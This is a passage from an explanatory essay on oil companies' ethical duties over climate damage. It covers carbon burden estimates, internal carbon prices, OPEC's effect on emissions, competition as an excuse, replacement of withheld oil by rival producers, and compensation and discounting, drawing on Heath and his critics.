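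Pástor and colleagues estimate what American emissions will cost the world if policy does not change. Their "carbon burden" is the present value of all future damage:

carbon burden = sum over future years of (emissions × damage per tonne) / (1 + ρ)^τ,

where τ is the number of years from now and ρ is the discount rate. At a rate of 2%, the burden of the United States at the end of 2023 was $87.1 trillion. That was 131% of the value of all American corporate equity and 61% of national wealth. The results run from 26% of equity, for emissions up to 2050 at a discount rate of 2.5%, to 269%, for all future years at 1.5%.

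Pástor and colleagues count all American emissions as corporate because nearly every tonne has some connection with a company's activities, but they say that households and governments share the responsibility. The comparison with equity therefore does not mean that companies alone owe the money. A carbon tax equal to the damage would not eliminate the stock market's value, because customers would pay part of the tax and emissions would fall.

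The damage also looks much larger beside share values than beside output. In 2023 American emissions did $1.28 trillion of damage, or 4.7% of GDP. Shareholders own only the profits, which are about 10% of output, so the damage is almost half of profits. Investors also discount risky profits at a higher rate than the study applies to climate damage. With rates of 6% and 2%, and no growth, the ratio of burden to share value is

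(4.7% / 10%) × (6% / 2%) = 1.41,

which is close to the baseline estimate.

A company can have a carbon burden as large as its market value even if the profit on every barrel it sells covers the damage from its operational emissions. At $204 a tonne, those emissions do about $10 of damage per barrel, a third of the $30 profit, so the barrel in the table passes the test for operational emissions by $20. Yet the same method as before, which multiplies that third by three for the difference in discount rates, gives a burden about equal to the company's market value.

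For a typical American energy company, the burden from direct emissions is 2.95 times its market value. Adding emissions from the energy it buys and from the rest of its supply chain, including its customers, raises the figure to 66 times. For a typical financial firm, the figure rises from 0.01 to 17 times, because the wider measure includes emissions from the companies it finances. Pástor and colleagues warn that adding these figures across firms would count the same emissions more than once, and note that a firm with a large burden may also provide large benefits to society.

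Estimates of the damage are smaller when they cover only one year of a company's direct emissions. *How Much Would Carbon Damage Cost if Corporations Paid for Their Emissions?* (Insurance Journal, 2023) describes a study of this kind, which found that the damage from nearly 15,000 public companies equalled about 44% of their profits. Nearly 90% of the damage came from four industries, including energy. The study left out emissions from the petrol that an oil company's customers burned.

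In theory, investors could make companies pay for some of the damage from their emissions by demanding higher returns from heavy emitters. The 2024 working-paper version of *Carbon Burden* finds that companies with higher carbon burdens do pay more for capital, but that the extra cost covers only a small fraction of the damage.

### Internal carbon prices

A company can try to act as if carbon had a price by using a shadow price, a charge it applies in its own decisions although nobody requires it to. Before approving a field, for example, it could subtract $100 for every tonne the project would emit. If the charge covers combustion, it takes $43 from the barrel in the example and leaves it $13 short of breaking even. If the charge covers only operations, it takes $5 and the barrel is still easily profitable. A shadow price of $190 on operations would cost the project less than half as much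 as one of $51 on combustion. The public therefore learns very little from an announced price unless the company also says which emissions it covers.

Disney, Microsoft and Shell have adopted internal charges for carbon emissions. In *Self-Imposed Carbon Taxes*, Marshall and Parra (2026) show that a company could do this purely for profit. In their model, a polluting firm competes with a clean rival whose product is slightly different. The polluter's headquarters charges its sales division for emissions. The division treats the charge as a cost and raises its price, which allows the rival to raise its price too. The polluter loses customers but earns more on each remaining sale, and the money from the charge stays inside the company.

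The most profitable internal charge in the model is

τ* = 3 / (4eσ),

where e is emissions per unit sold and σ measures how readily customers switch between the firms. In a simple case where both equal 1 and production costs nothing, the charge is 0.75. The polluter's price rises from 1 to 1.5 and its rival's from 1 to 1.25. The polluter's market share falls from 50% to 37.5%, but its profit rises by 12.5%.

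The formula does not include climate damage, so a company could set this charge without considering the harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does. An internal carbon price is therefore weak evidence that managers are following Heath's rule. They may be exploiting another market failure, since the firm profits by weakening competition. Marshall and Parra find that the charge can still make the market more efficient when the damage is large enough, because it moves customers to the clean product.

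Their result is purely theoretical and probably has limited application to crude oil. Oil from different producers is much the same, so buyers switch easily. In the model, that means a high σ, and the most profitable charge falls towards zero. An oil company's rivals also sell a product that emits carbon. If an oil company applied a large charge to combustion and turned down fields because of it, short-run profit would be a less likely explanation.

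### Acting without the right price

Endörfer and Larue object that managers lack the information Heath's rule requires, and they illustrate this with the factory on the river. Its managers would have to know how much the neighbours mind the pollution and how much money they would accept to put up with it. If the managers offered a payment, it would probably be too much or too little. An oil company's managers would need the same information about the several billion people its emissions affect.

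However, the company does not always need the exact figure. Its $40 barrel fails if a tonne does more than about $70 of damage, so managers who accept the EPA's range can decide without choosing between $128 and $356. A barrel that costs $10 to produce is harder to judge because it breaks even at about $140 a tonne, which is inside the range. The objection is therefore stronger for oil that is cheap to produce.

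A company that refuses to estimate the damage is in effect making its decisions as if the damage were zero, which is further from the truth than any of the estimates above. Oil companies also invest in fields based on what they think oil will sell for in 20 years, which nobody knows.

A more worrying problem is that managers can choose the estimate that suits them. At $51 a tonne the $40 barrel is acceptable and at $128 it is not, and both figures have official backing. A duty has little force if the company can pick the number after seeing the result. The company could reduce the temptation by committing to a published estimate in advance and disclosing which emissions the estimate covers.

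Heath sometimes sets a lower standard that requires less knowledge. Endörfer and Larue quote a passage in which he calls the efficient outcome for the whole economy "irrelevant" to day-to-day life, since every voluntary exchange is already a Pareto improvement. They reply that this standard is too weak, because a monopolist's customers also gain from buying at an inflated price. The standard is weaker still for oil, because a sale of petrol leaves the victims of warming worse off and so is not a Pareto improvement. Heath needs his rule about externalities to criticise such a sale, and applying that rule requires an estimate of the damage.

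### A cartel that reduces emissions

The theorem of the second best is a problem even for a company that knows the damage exactly. Suppose the $30 gap between the barrel's price and its cost exists because a cartel restricts supply, and competition would lower the price from $70 to $40. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $70 of damage, the barrel does $30 of damage, and the cartel's mark-up has the same effect on sales as a correct carbon tax. Breaking up the cartel would make the market less efficient, because people who value a barrel at $50 would start buying oil that costs society $70. The cartel would still sell too much oil if the damage were $190 a tonne, and too little if it were $51.

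Something like this may have happened with OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (2024), Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues estimate that OPEC's market power prevented more than 67 billion tonnes of emissions between 1970 and 2021. They value the avoided damage at $4,073 billion, or about $61 a tonne, and find that it outweighs the welfare loss from distorting where oil is produced.

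That loss is real because when producers with cheap oil limit their output, others meet part of the demand from more expensive fields. An earlier paper by Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (2017), estimates the waste due to OPEC's market power between 1970 and 2014 at $105 billion to $163 billion. NBER's *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC's Collusive Behavior* explains that the cartel's influence on prices moves production among its members as well as between members and other countries.

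*Emperor Has No Clothes* disputes that OPEC works as a cartel. It calls the idea a "rational myth" that survives because membership brings governments political benefits, though it allows that Saudi Arabia probably has some market power of its own. If OPEC is not a cartel, it deserves less credit for the avoided emissions. The theoretical problem would remain, because any producer able to raise prices would also reduce emissions by doing so.

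Heath tells firms to exploit neither market power nor externalities. A cartel member that left and pumped as much oil as it could sell at a profit would stop exploiting market power but increase the damage to the climate. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, concludes that Heath's approach does not apply outside ideal conditions. Heath accepts that managers may need to adapt his rules when too few people comply with them. Endörfer and Larue object that he does not specify when managers may do this, so a firm could keep adapting the rules until they permitted business as usual.

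The cartel example shows that a company should not apply Heath's rules one at a time. If a tonne does $190 of damage, a producer that followed both rules would give up the cartel's mark-up and charge itself for the climate damage, which would bring the price of its barrel to $122. That is more than the cartel charges, so the producer would have no reason to flood the market with oil at $40. The choice is harder for a producer that can follow only one rule. When the damage is this large, quitting the cartel and selling more oil would make matters worse, and Heath's reason for the rule against market power would count against quitting.

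The cartel is still not a climate policy, because its members restrict output to the level that earns them the most, however much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does. They would keep doing so even if governments introduced a correct carbon tax, and the price of oil would then be too high. But competition authorities would struggle to distinguish the cartel from a group of oil companies that agreed to produce less for the sake of the climate, since both would raise the price of oil and could raise their members' profits.

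## Acting alone when rivals will not

Without an agreement, an oil company that produces less for the sake of the climate acts alone, while its rivals remain free to sell more. Managers who decline to do this usually say that restraint would ruin the company or that it would change nothing, and often they say both. In 2015 Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, told the Irish parliament that if the bank had stopped lending during the property bubble, it would have suffered, and within a week competitors would have met its customers' demand for loans "with glee". Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, quote him as an example of companies appealing to competitive pressure. AI developers make similar appeals.

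The claim that restraint would ruin a company is independent of the claim that it would achieve nothing. A sacrifice that bankrupts a company might still do a great deal of good, and a futile one might cost almost nothing. The threat of ruin affects how much to blame a company that failed in its duty. But if restraint would change nothing, the company may have had no duty to hold back.

### Ruin as an excuse

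In a passage from his 2014 book that Endörfer and Larue quote, Heath predicts that any firm that began to respect all his constraints by itself would soon disappear from the market. He thinks the firm still has its obligations, because other people's failure to meet theirs does not cancel them. In a 2018 article, "But Everyone Else Is Doing It", he argues that competitive pressure can sometimes excuse a breach, though the breach remains a serious wrong.

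An excuse gives others a reason to blame an agent less, while a justification shows that the agent did nothing wrong. Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, argues that widespread bad practice can justify, not merely excuse, a manager's joining in if five conditions hold. The distinction matters in practice because a justified company has nothing to make up for, while an excused company has still wronged people and may owe them something, even if nobody should blame it.

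According to Silver and Garofalo, Heath accepts competition as an excuse only from companies that have lobbied for arrangements that would have prevented them from acting wrongly. One of his cases is the American pulp and paper industry around 2009, when a regulatory loophole rewarded firms for burning more fossil fuel. Firms used the loophole to avoid bankruptcy, although the environmental harm was clear. On Heath's view, a struggling paper company could plead competition only if it had also tried to get such loopholes closed.

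Silver and Garofalo draw on Thomas Hobbes to work out when pressure excuses breaking a moral rule. Hobbes thought that where people have no common authority, anyone who follows moral rules when others do not becomes prey to them. Silver and Garofalo derive two conditions for an excuse from this. The agent must have no assurance that others will observe the norms that protect it, and the breach must be necessary to protect the agent's vital interests, such as survival. They argue that many companies meet the first condition. Governments stop companies from blowing up each other's factories, but they let a company ruin its competitors in a price war, and competition law encourages the rivalry.

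The second condition is much harder to meet. Managers and shareholders rarely face a threat to their own vital interests, since in most rich countries the law and the welfare state protect them if the company fails. (A manager whose boss threatens to fire him may instead have the excuse of duress.) The company's survival would therefore have to matter morally in its own right. Few philosophers believe that it does, and even List and Pettit deny that companies have rights. A company that uses its survival as an excuse claims a higher moral status than it needs to be responsible for its emissions.

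Silver and Garofalo add that even if companies have no excuse, the public may have no standing to blame them. People set up competitive markets, benefit from them, and can foresee that companies under pressure will behave badly. This argument is reasonable when applied to a voter who drives to work on cheap petrol, but it applies less to victims in poor countries and not at all to people who have not been born yet.

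Suppose, though, that an oil company's survival does matter morally. A large company might sell 500 million barrels a year at the earlier example's $30 margin, earning $15 billion. If it withheld one million barrels, it would lose $30 million, or 0.2% of its profit. If it paid in full for its operational emissions at $204 a tonne, it would still keep $20 a barrel. Neither sacrifice threatens its survival, so competition does not excuse the company for refusing to make them.

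Silver and Garofalo use a more generous test, which excuses a company when compliance would put it at a competitive disadvantage. They reason that a disadvantage endangers the company's vital interests, but a company that earns $14.97 billion instead of $15 billion is in no danger. Even their test does not excuse monopolies, companies that have captured their regulators, or companies that their governments actively protect. Many state-owned producers therefore probably have no excuse.

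The excuse looks stronger if the company has to charge itself for combustion, because a charge of $82 on a barrel with a $30 margin would close the field. But rivals are to blame for only a small part of this loss. In the earlier example of a tax on the whole industry, producers kept $43 a barrel, so a company with costs of $40 earned $3. The company gives up $30 a barrel by acting alone, but it would have lost $27 of that even if every rival had paid too. The remaining $3 could still decide whether the company survives, and it can blame the competition for that part. The owner of a field that produces oil for $60 a barrel can't blame rivals, because that field would close under the tax as well.

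A company that is expanding has a weaker excuse than one that is struggling to survive. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, whose view Silver and Garofalo discuss, excused only defensive breaches, though Heath criticises this approach. Berkey cites a 2019 report that major oil companies, including ExxonMobil and Shell, were on course to raise production by 35% between 2018 and 2030. A company that says it has to grow to keep up with its rivals would need to show that not growing would endanger it.

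### How rivals replace withheld oil

The claim that restraint would change nothing is an old one in climate politics. *Carbon Leakage and the Argument from No Difference* (Rendall, 2015) traces it through the American Senate's opposition to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Senator Wendell Ford of Kentucky argued that developing countries would make up every ton that rich countries cut, "and then some". The philosopher Jonathan Glover called this kind of reasoning the argument from no difference: if I don't do it, someone else will.

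Even a single tonne of carbon dioxide has a social cost, so managers are wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that one company's emissions are too small to matter. A million barrels of oil release 430,000 tonnes when customers burn them, which does about $82 million of damage at $190 a tonne. The harder problem is that some of this damage would happen even if the company didn't sell the oil.

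When a company withholds oil, the world price rises slightly. Rivals then find it worthwhile to produce more, and customers use less. Suppose that a 1% rise in price leads rivals to increase output by s% and customers to cut consumption by d%. The price rises until the two responses together fill the gap, so for a company that supplies a small part of the market,

share replaced = s / (s + d).

If s is 0.3 and d is 0.2, rivals replace 60% of the withheld oil. If d is 0.075, they replace 80%. They replace all of it only if customers do not respond to the price at all, or if rivals supply as much as anyone wants at the old price, as a cartel with spare capacity could choose to do for a while.

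Rendall notes that many studies find that only a minority of emissions "leak" abroad when a country cuts its own. This is bad news for a company that hopes to help by producing less, because lower leakage from cuts in consumption means that rivals replace more of the oil it withholds, not less. When a country burns less oil, the world price falls, so other countries burn more and producers pump less. The share that leaks through the oil price is d / (s + d), which is also the share that rivals do not replace when a producer withholds oil. If 40% of a cut in consumption leaks in this way, rivals replace 60% of a cut in production.

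The earlier estimate of the emissions that OPEC's market power prevented is better evidence that withholding oil can work, because it already allows for the extra oil that other producers supplied. But it does not show what share of the withheld oil they replaced, and OPEC held back far more than one investor-owned company could. The 60% and 80% in the following calculation are therefore assumptions.

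If the company withholds one million barrels, it gives up $30 million. If rivals replace 60% of that oil, the world avoids 172,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would have caused about $33 million in damage at $190 a tonne. If they replace 80%, it avoids 86,000 tonnes and about $16 million in damage. The damage avoided equals the company's sacrifice when rivals replace about 63%. The table shows the damage avoided, in millions of dollars, at other values per tonne.

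| Damage per tonne | No replacement | 60% replaced | 80% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| $128 | 55 | 22 | 11 |
| $190 | 82 | 33 | 16 |
| $204 | 88 | 35 | 18 |
| $356 | 153 | 61 | 31 |

The earlier test, which the barrel failed by $52 at $190 a tonne, assumed that nobody would burn a withheld barrel. If rivals replace 60% of the withheld oil, the gain from withholding a barrel falls from $52 to about $3. The gain also depends on the emissions from producing the replacement oil. Extracting and refining the company's own oil emits 0.05 tonnes a barrel. If the company withholds a million barrels and rivals replace 80% of them with equally clean oil, it avoids 96,000 tonnes of emissions. If the rivals' extraction and refining emit twice as much, it avoids only 56,000.

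These figures compare the company's sacrifice with the damage avoided, and are not a full account of welfare. Customers lose the use of some oil, rivals earn more, and the higher price moves money from all oil buyers to all oil sellers. In a competitive market, the extra barrels would cost rivals close to $70 each to produce, so society's loss before counting the climate would equal the company's $30 million. With 60% replacement, customers would go without 400,000 barrels worth $30 more than they cost to produce, a loss of $12 million. Rivals would produce the other 600,000 at $30 more per barrel than the company would have spent, a loss of $18 million.

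If rivals could produce the extra oil for $40 a barrel, only the $12 million would be a loss to society. With 80% replacement, that loss would be $6 million, well below the $16 million of damage avoided. Restraint therefore does more good when rivals have been holding back cheap oil than when they have to open expensive fields.

Under Heath's theory, managers should behave as though markets were perfectly competitive. They would therefore ignore substitution, because rivals in such a market would also pay for their carbon. But the rule is meant to promote efficiency, and if rivals in a competitive market replace 80% of the oil a company withholds, the company gives up $30 million to prevent $16 million of damage. It seems better to let managers consider substitution when deciding whether to withhold oil. They should commit in advance to an outside estimate of it, as with the damage per tonne.

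None of this excuses a company from cleaning up its own operations. If it repairs a leaking pipe, no rival has a reason to release the methane instead.

### Profiting from harm that would happen anyway

Rendall grants the strongest version of the argument from no difference and considers a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and make faster progress. Rendall thinks George may defensibly accept the job but may not keep everything he earns. The salary comes from work that harms people, and Rendall calls keeping such gains unjust enrichment, even when the victims would have suffered just as much without George.

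Rendall concludes that people in George's position should give up their gains until they are as well off as they would have been under their next-best permissible option, or modestly better off. George could spend the money he gives up on lobbying against chemical weapons. He does not have to give up his whole salary, because if he had to, he would turn the job down, and the other chemist would take it and give up nothing.

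Rendall applies this to rich countries, but it extends naturally to an oil company. Suppose the company earned $30 million from its million barrels but could have earned $10 million by investing the same money harmlessly elsewhere. It could keep $10 million or a little more and would owe almost $20 million, even if rivals would have replaced every barrel. Rendall thinks rich countries would do the most good by spending such money on preventing climate change, for example by funding energy research or helping poorer countries that cut emissions. An oil company could do the same.

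One objection is that the company owes the victims nothing, because it could permissibly have left the oil in the ground, and they are no worse off if it pumps the oil and keeps the money. Rendall replies that we have good reason to let people turn down jobs even when accepting would do more good, because a life without that freedom would be miserable. He sees no comparable reason to let them keep the profits of harmful work. This is persuasive about George, to whom the freedom to refuse matters a great deal. A company needs this freedom less, so one could also conclude that it should pump the oil and give the profit away.

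Rendall's principle also bases the payment on the gain, regardless of the harm. A company would owe nothing for a field that earned no more than its next-best investment, although the oil does as much damage as any other. Rendall accepts that George would likewise owe nothing if his job paid badly, but answers that other considerations, such as the risk that the work would corrupt him, would then count against taking it. For oil, the principle works best as a minimum payment for very profitable companies that say their rivals would have sold the same fuel.

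### Influence on other companies

Schwenkenbecher rejects the idea that people have a duty to act only if their own action makes a difference. If everyone followed that rule, each polluter could truthfully say that its own emissions did not matter, and together they would do enormous harm. She starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that people can have a duty to contribute to a joint effort even when no single contribution makes a difference. One of his conditions is that they believe enough others will also contribute. In climate policy that belief is often false, so on Parfit's account nobody would have to go first.

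Schwenkenbecher therefore changes the condition so that each agent need only believe that others are likely to act if it does. Well-known companies that publicise their actions have the most influence, so they have the strongest reason to act first. She concedes that an agent may then have no duty if nothing it does would make others more likely to contribute, unless it can contribute without any sacrifice. She also mentions a more radical alternative, in which a shared duty can exist whenever everyone can see what needs doing and what their own part is.

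Schwenkenbecher's argument works well for a company's own carbon footprint, which is the case she has in mind. A company that shows it can stop its methane leaks cheaply gives others a method to copy and makes it harder for them to tell a regulator that nobody can do it. But a company that withholds oil raises the price, which makes its competitors' next field more profitable. Its example would have to outweigh that incentive. The example might persuade investors or legislators, but there is little reason to expect it to persuade a rival that has already decided to expand.

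### Selling a field

An oil company can reduce its reported emissions by selling a field. Suppose the field produces a million barrels a year and the buyer keeps producing at the same rate. The seller's reported emissions fall by 480,000 tonnes a year if it counts both combustion and operations, but the world's emissions do not change. The seller also gives up little, because a buyer who expects a $30 margin per barrel will pay for it.

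A sale can increase emissions. If the new owner flares more gas and leaves leaks unrepaired, so that operational emissions double to 0.1 tonnes a barrel, the field releases another 50,000 tonnes a year. At $190 a tonne, that is $9.5 million of additional damage. A careful company that knows this would do better to keep the field and run it well, or to close it if the damage avoided, after allowing for substitution by other producers, exceeds the cost. If it does sell, it can choose a responsible buyer, write limits on flaring into the contract and make sure money is set aside to clean up the site.

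The seller may reply that if it had refused, the buyer would have bought a similar field from somebody else. The buyer might have got the oil elsewhere, but this field would have stayed with a careful owner. On Rendall's reasoning, the seller also has to account for the sale price, which is high partly because nobody will charge the buyer for the damage.

The same reasoning can favour buying a field. A company that buys one from a careless owner and fixes its leaks may prevent more emissions than it would by staying away. But the benefit comes from the repairs, so it does not justify drilling new wells there.

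### Rules that bind rivals

A company that says competition prevents it from doing more has a reason to want rules for the whole industry. Hobbes held that moral laws always bind people in conscience, so people must want everyone to follow them even when it is too dangerous to act on them alone. Similarly, Heath's condition on the excuse means that a company cannot plead that rivals force it to sell unpriced carbon while it fights a carbon price that those rivals would also have to pay. Endorsing a carbon tax in principle while opposing every bill that contained one would not help much either.

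A carbon price that covered all producers and customers would address both defenses. No company would lose business to rivals who escaped the charge, and if one company declined to produce a barrel of oil, nobody else could sell a replacement without paying the charge. The companies would still lose money, which may explain why a company opposes the price. But competition does not excuse that opposition, since everyone would be subject to the same rule.

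Companies could also limit production by agreement, which would leave fewer rivals to replace the withheld oil. Suppose that the members of an agreement supply half the market and do not respond to a higher price. With the earlier values of 0.3 and 0.2, outsiders can respond only half as much as the whole industry could, so the share replaced falls from 60% to

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.2) = 43%.

Each million barrels withheld would now avoid about 246,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, preventing $47 million in damage at $190 a tonne. A member could still lose at most $30 million on those barrels, and it would earn more on the oil it continued to sell.

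That extra revenue is one reason to distrust the agreement. Claassen and Gerbrandy (2018), in *Doing Good Together*, point out that on a purely economic reading of competition law, agreements between firms are suspect even when they serve a public aim, because they may raise prices and leave consumers worse off. Companies that want to act together would therefore do better to ask governments for a carbon price or a legal production limit, and to let public officials set its level. Meanwhile, they could agree on standards for leaks and flaring, which need not restrict how much oil anyone sells.

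## Compensation, poverty and future people under an efficiency test

A carbon price that covered every producer would stop the sales that cost the world more than they are worth, but the remaining sales would still do damage. In the earlier example, a barrel that passes the test at $51 a tonne earns the company $30 and does $22 of damage. The world as a whole is $8 better off, but the company keeps the $30 and the people who suffer the damage receive nothing.

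If the company paid them $22 and kept $8, nobody would be worse off and the sale would be an actual Pareto improvement. Without the payment, it is only a potential one, meaning that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Economists call a change that meets this weaker standard Kaldor-Hicks efficient, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who introduced the idea in 1939. Heutel and Kelleher (2024), in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing*, know of no moral philosopher who has embraced this standard. A change can meet it even by enriching the best-off people at the expense of the worst-off, as long as compensation is possible.

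### Mutual benefit and the right to emit

Heath's arguments from efficiency appeal to "mutual benefit, or win–win transformations" (quoted in Endörfer and Larue). This seems to require actual Pareto improvements, which would rule out the uncompensated barrel. But Heath cannot require them of every business decision. Young points out in *Against Paretianism* (2021) that a firm that cuts its prices to win customers makes its rivals worse off, and Heath wants firms to compete this way. The weaker standard permits both the price cut and the uncompensated barrel.

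Moriarty (2020), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, argues that Heath slides from the stricter standard to something like the weaker one. Breaking up a monopoly, for example, helps customers but reduces the monopolist's profits, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Blunden (2021), in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, accepts this but defends Heath. On his reading, firms should avoid market failures because accurate prices allow as many mutually beneficial exchanges as possible, even if somebody loses when prices change. This is a reasonable answer about monopoly, since a former monopolist has no obvious claim to inflated profits. It is less helpful for people whose crops fail, who can be harmed by an exchange that benefits both buyer and seller.

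Heath's benchmark of perfect competition seems to offer victims of pollution more. Young explains that with perfect property rights, polluters would have to agree on a price with their victims before polluting. A company that imitated such a market would therefore pay victims for the damage, rather than just subtract it in its own calculations.

However, efficiency does not determine who holds the property right. Suppose the barrel earns the company $30 and, at $190 a tonne, does $82 of damage. If the victims have a right to a stable climate, the company would have to pay them $82, so it leaves the oil in the ground. If the company has a right to emit, the victims could pay it $31 to leave the oil there. Both results are efficient, but the victims lose $31 in the second case and nothing in the first. At $51 a tonne, the barrel does $22 of damage and the company produces it under either rule,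 but the victims are compensated only if they hold the right. A theory that requires companies to compensate people therefore needs a further claim, such as a right not to be harmed.

Young proposes replacing Pareto efficiency with the principle that firms should not use tactics that capture more wealth than they create. He tentatively measures wealth by the Kaldor-Hicks standard. Read literally, his principle forbids some sales of the barrel that the standard alone would allow. If the customer values the oil at exactly $70, the sale creates $8 of wealth after subtracting the damage, but the company takes $30, so the principle forbids it. If the customer values the oil at $100, the sale creates $38 and the company may keep its whole profit, although the victims are no better off than in the first case.

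Heath could answer that people gain from the market as a whole even when they lose from particular sales. A petrol station that loses customers to a rival still benefits from price cuts elsewhere. In *Environmental Justice, Capitalism, Democracy*, Budolfson raises a similar possibility about the global poor, who some experts think gain a great deal from the world economy, perhaps enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Cheap fuel adds to that gain by lowering the cost of transport and fertiliser. But the argument has to hold for each group of victims, including those who trade very little. It also compares today's market with no market at all, when a market that charged for carbon and paid the victims would give them most of the same benefits.

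### The value of a dollar to a poor person

Economists usually measure a loss by what people would pay to avoid it, and people with little money cannot pay much. If a flood destroys a $500 hut and a $500,000 holiday home, the holiday home counts for a thousand times as much, although the family in the hut may have lost everything they owned.

An economist can correct for this by multiplying each loss by a weight,

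w = (Y / y)^η,

where Y is a reference income, y is the income of the person who bears the loss, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If η is 1, a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

Suppose that the company's shareholders earn $60,000 a year, and so do the people who bear nine-tenths of the $22 of damage. The others earn $6,000. With η at 1, the weighted damage is

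$19.80 × 1 + $2.20 × 10 = $41.80,

and the barrel that passed by $8 now fails by about $12. This does not mean that the company should leave the oil in the ground if it has a better option. It could sell the barrel and pay the victims $22, which would leave them no worse off and the company $8 richer. Weights matter most when nobody is going to pay.

Differences in income complicate the search for a correct carbon price. Heutel and Kelleher explain that a market can have many efficient outcomes, each with a different distribution of income and perhaps a different tax. If people in poor countries were richer, they would pay more to avoid climate damage, and the efficient price could be higher. A company that adopts a standard estimate of the damage therefore also accepts the estimate's assumptions about the value of poor people's losses.

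Budolfson criticises the tax itself. Economists favour a uniform carbon price because it leads every emitter to make all the cuts that cost less than the tax, which achieves a given reduction as cheaply as possible. But a dollar of tax does more harm to a poor household than to a rich one. In rich countries, poor households also spend a larger share of their income on goods that take a lot of carbon to produce.

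A government can solve much of this problem by returning the money. Suppose a poor household emits 10 tonnes and a rich one emits 40. A tax of $50 a tonne costs the poor household $500 and the rich one $2,000. If the government divides the $2,500 equally, the poor household ends up $750 ahead, and both still have a reason to emit less. Budolfson supports carbon pricing with measures like this. He blames political systems that leave them out, and rejects the view that capitalism makes a fair response to climate change impossible.

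He has another objection that returning the money would not resolve. A uniform tax might lead a company to close a large, remote plant and move its production to a cleaner one in a city. Total pollution would fall by half but rise where most people live. This is a serious problem for soot, which harms the people nearby. It matters less for carbon dioxide, which warms the planet equally wherever a plant releases it, but burning fuel often produces both.

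*An Ethical Pollution Tax* (Heutel, 2026) examines how four ethical objections could change the size of a carbon tax: equity, incommensurability (the idea that some losses have no common measure with money), civic responsibility, and commodification (treating pollution as something to buy and sell). It derives a tax to meet each objection and estimates the result with a model of the American economy. Some objections probably have little effect on the tax, while others can raise it fivefold. At five times $51, the charge on the barrel would be $110, and the barrel would fail the efficiency test by $80. The range covers all four objections, so it does not show that concern for the poor alone would multiply the tax by five.

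### Damage a century from now

Much of the damage from a barrel of oil burned today will happen decades later, so estimates of that damage depend heavily on the discount rate. A loss of $1 million in 100 years is valued today at about $52,000 at a rate of 3%, $138,000 at 2% and $905,000 at 0.1%. Heath defends both carbon pricing and discounting in his 2021 book, *Philosophical Foundations of Climate Change Policy*.

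A common argument for discounting is that money can grow. If investments earn 2% a year after inflation, $138,000 becomes $1 million in a century. Spending $200,000 today to prevent a $1 million loss in 2126 would therefore be wasteful, because somebody could invest $138,000 for the victims and have $62,000 left over. This is a good argument if somebody does invest the money for them. If the oil company pays it out in dividends and the shareholders spend it, people in 2126 suffer the damage without compensation. The discounted figure is what it would cost today to compensate them, so the efficiency test again relies on compensation that nobody is required to pay.

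Another argument is that later generations will probably be richer, so each dollar will matter less to them. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, people in a century will be 4.4 times as rich. With η at 1, a dollar they lose counts for about 23 cents. But the same reasoning also gives extra weight to poor people alive today, so using it only where it lowers the damage estimate would be inconsistent.

Average growth also doesn't show who the victims are. If a farmer who earns $2,000 today has a descendant in 2126 who is 4.4 times as rich, the descendant will earn about $8,900. By the same formula, a dollar of damage to her should count almost seven times as much as a dollar lost today by an American who earns $60,000. With a discount rate based on average growth, it would count less than a quarter as much as a dollar lost today.

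Some economists also discount for impatience. Heutel and Kelleher explain that in an efficient market, the interest rate matches each person's willingness to trade consumption now for consumption later. That is a sensible way to treat someone who would rather have a holiday this year than next, but it does not justify making someone else bear a loss because she was born later. A discount rate of 0.1% largely avoids this problem, and may suit comparisons of people's wellbeing if one allows for a small chance that humanity will die out. But applying that rate directly to money leaves out almost all the effects of growth.

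Present people could also cut emissions without giving anything up, which the philosopher John Broome calls "efficiency without sacrifice". Suppose the cuts cost people today $100 billion and prevent future losses with a present value of $300 billion. Governments could borrow $100 billion to cover today's costs and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt. Those taxpayers would still be $200 billion better off as a group, and no one would be worse off if each taxpayer's gain covered their share of the repayments.

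Compared with continuing to emit, this is an actual Pareto improvement, but it is an odd form of justice because the victims pay the polluters to stop. It might still be the best deal future people can get if present voters refuse to make sacrifices. However, an oil company cannot use it to defend its profits, since nobody has arranged the deal.

Heutel and Kelleher find a similar gap in the work of the economist William Nordhaus. He calculates the carbon tax for an efficient outcome in which everyone would be better off than now. He calls the result optimal, but never recommends the transfers needed to reach it. Without those transfers, the tax may leave some people worse off, and mutual benefit no longer justifies it, even if arranging the transfers is a job for policymakers.

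### Distribution as a task for the state

Heath gives much the same answer to complaints about distribution. Blunden describes Heath's theory as a division of moral labour, in which companies pursue efficiency while the state corrects market failures and promotes equality. Heath thinks capitalism can be just only as part of a welfare state that redistributes some of what the market produces.

One practical reason for the division is that a manager who sets prices by need instead of scarcity gives everyone else in the economy misleading information, so some worthwhile exchanges do not take place. A government can let the market set prices and redistribute income through taxes. Taxes have costs too, which Blunden, following Heath, puts at an average of 15 cents for every dollar raised. A carbon tax is especially attractive because it corrects a wrong price and raises money for redistribution.

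By the second welfare theorem, a perfectly competitive market can reach any efficient distribution, including a fairly equal one, if people start with the right assets. Real markets never meet the theorem's conditions, so Blunden instead rests Heath's case on the empirical generalisation that governments usually lose less efficiency than companies do when they promote equality. He also notes that company duties based only on efficiency do not explain why a company must not evade a tax whose sole purpose is redistribution, even though Heath's division of labour depends on companies paying it.

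Budolfson argues that even if equity is somebody else's job, as some economists say, this could at most justify economists in ignoring equity, and could not justify a policy that ignores it. Similarly, an oil company can leave distribution to the state only if there is a state that can handle it.

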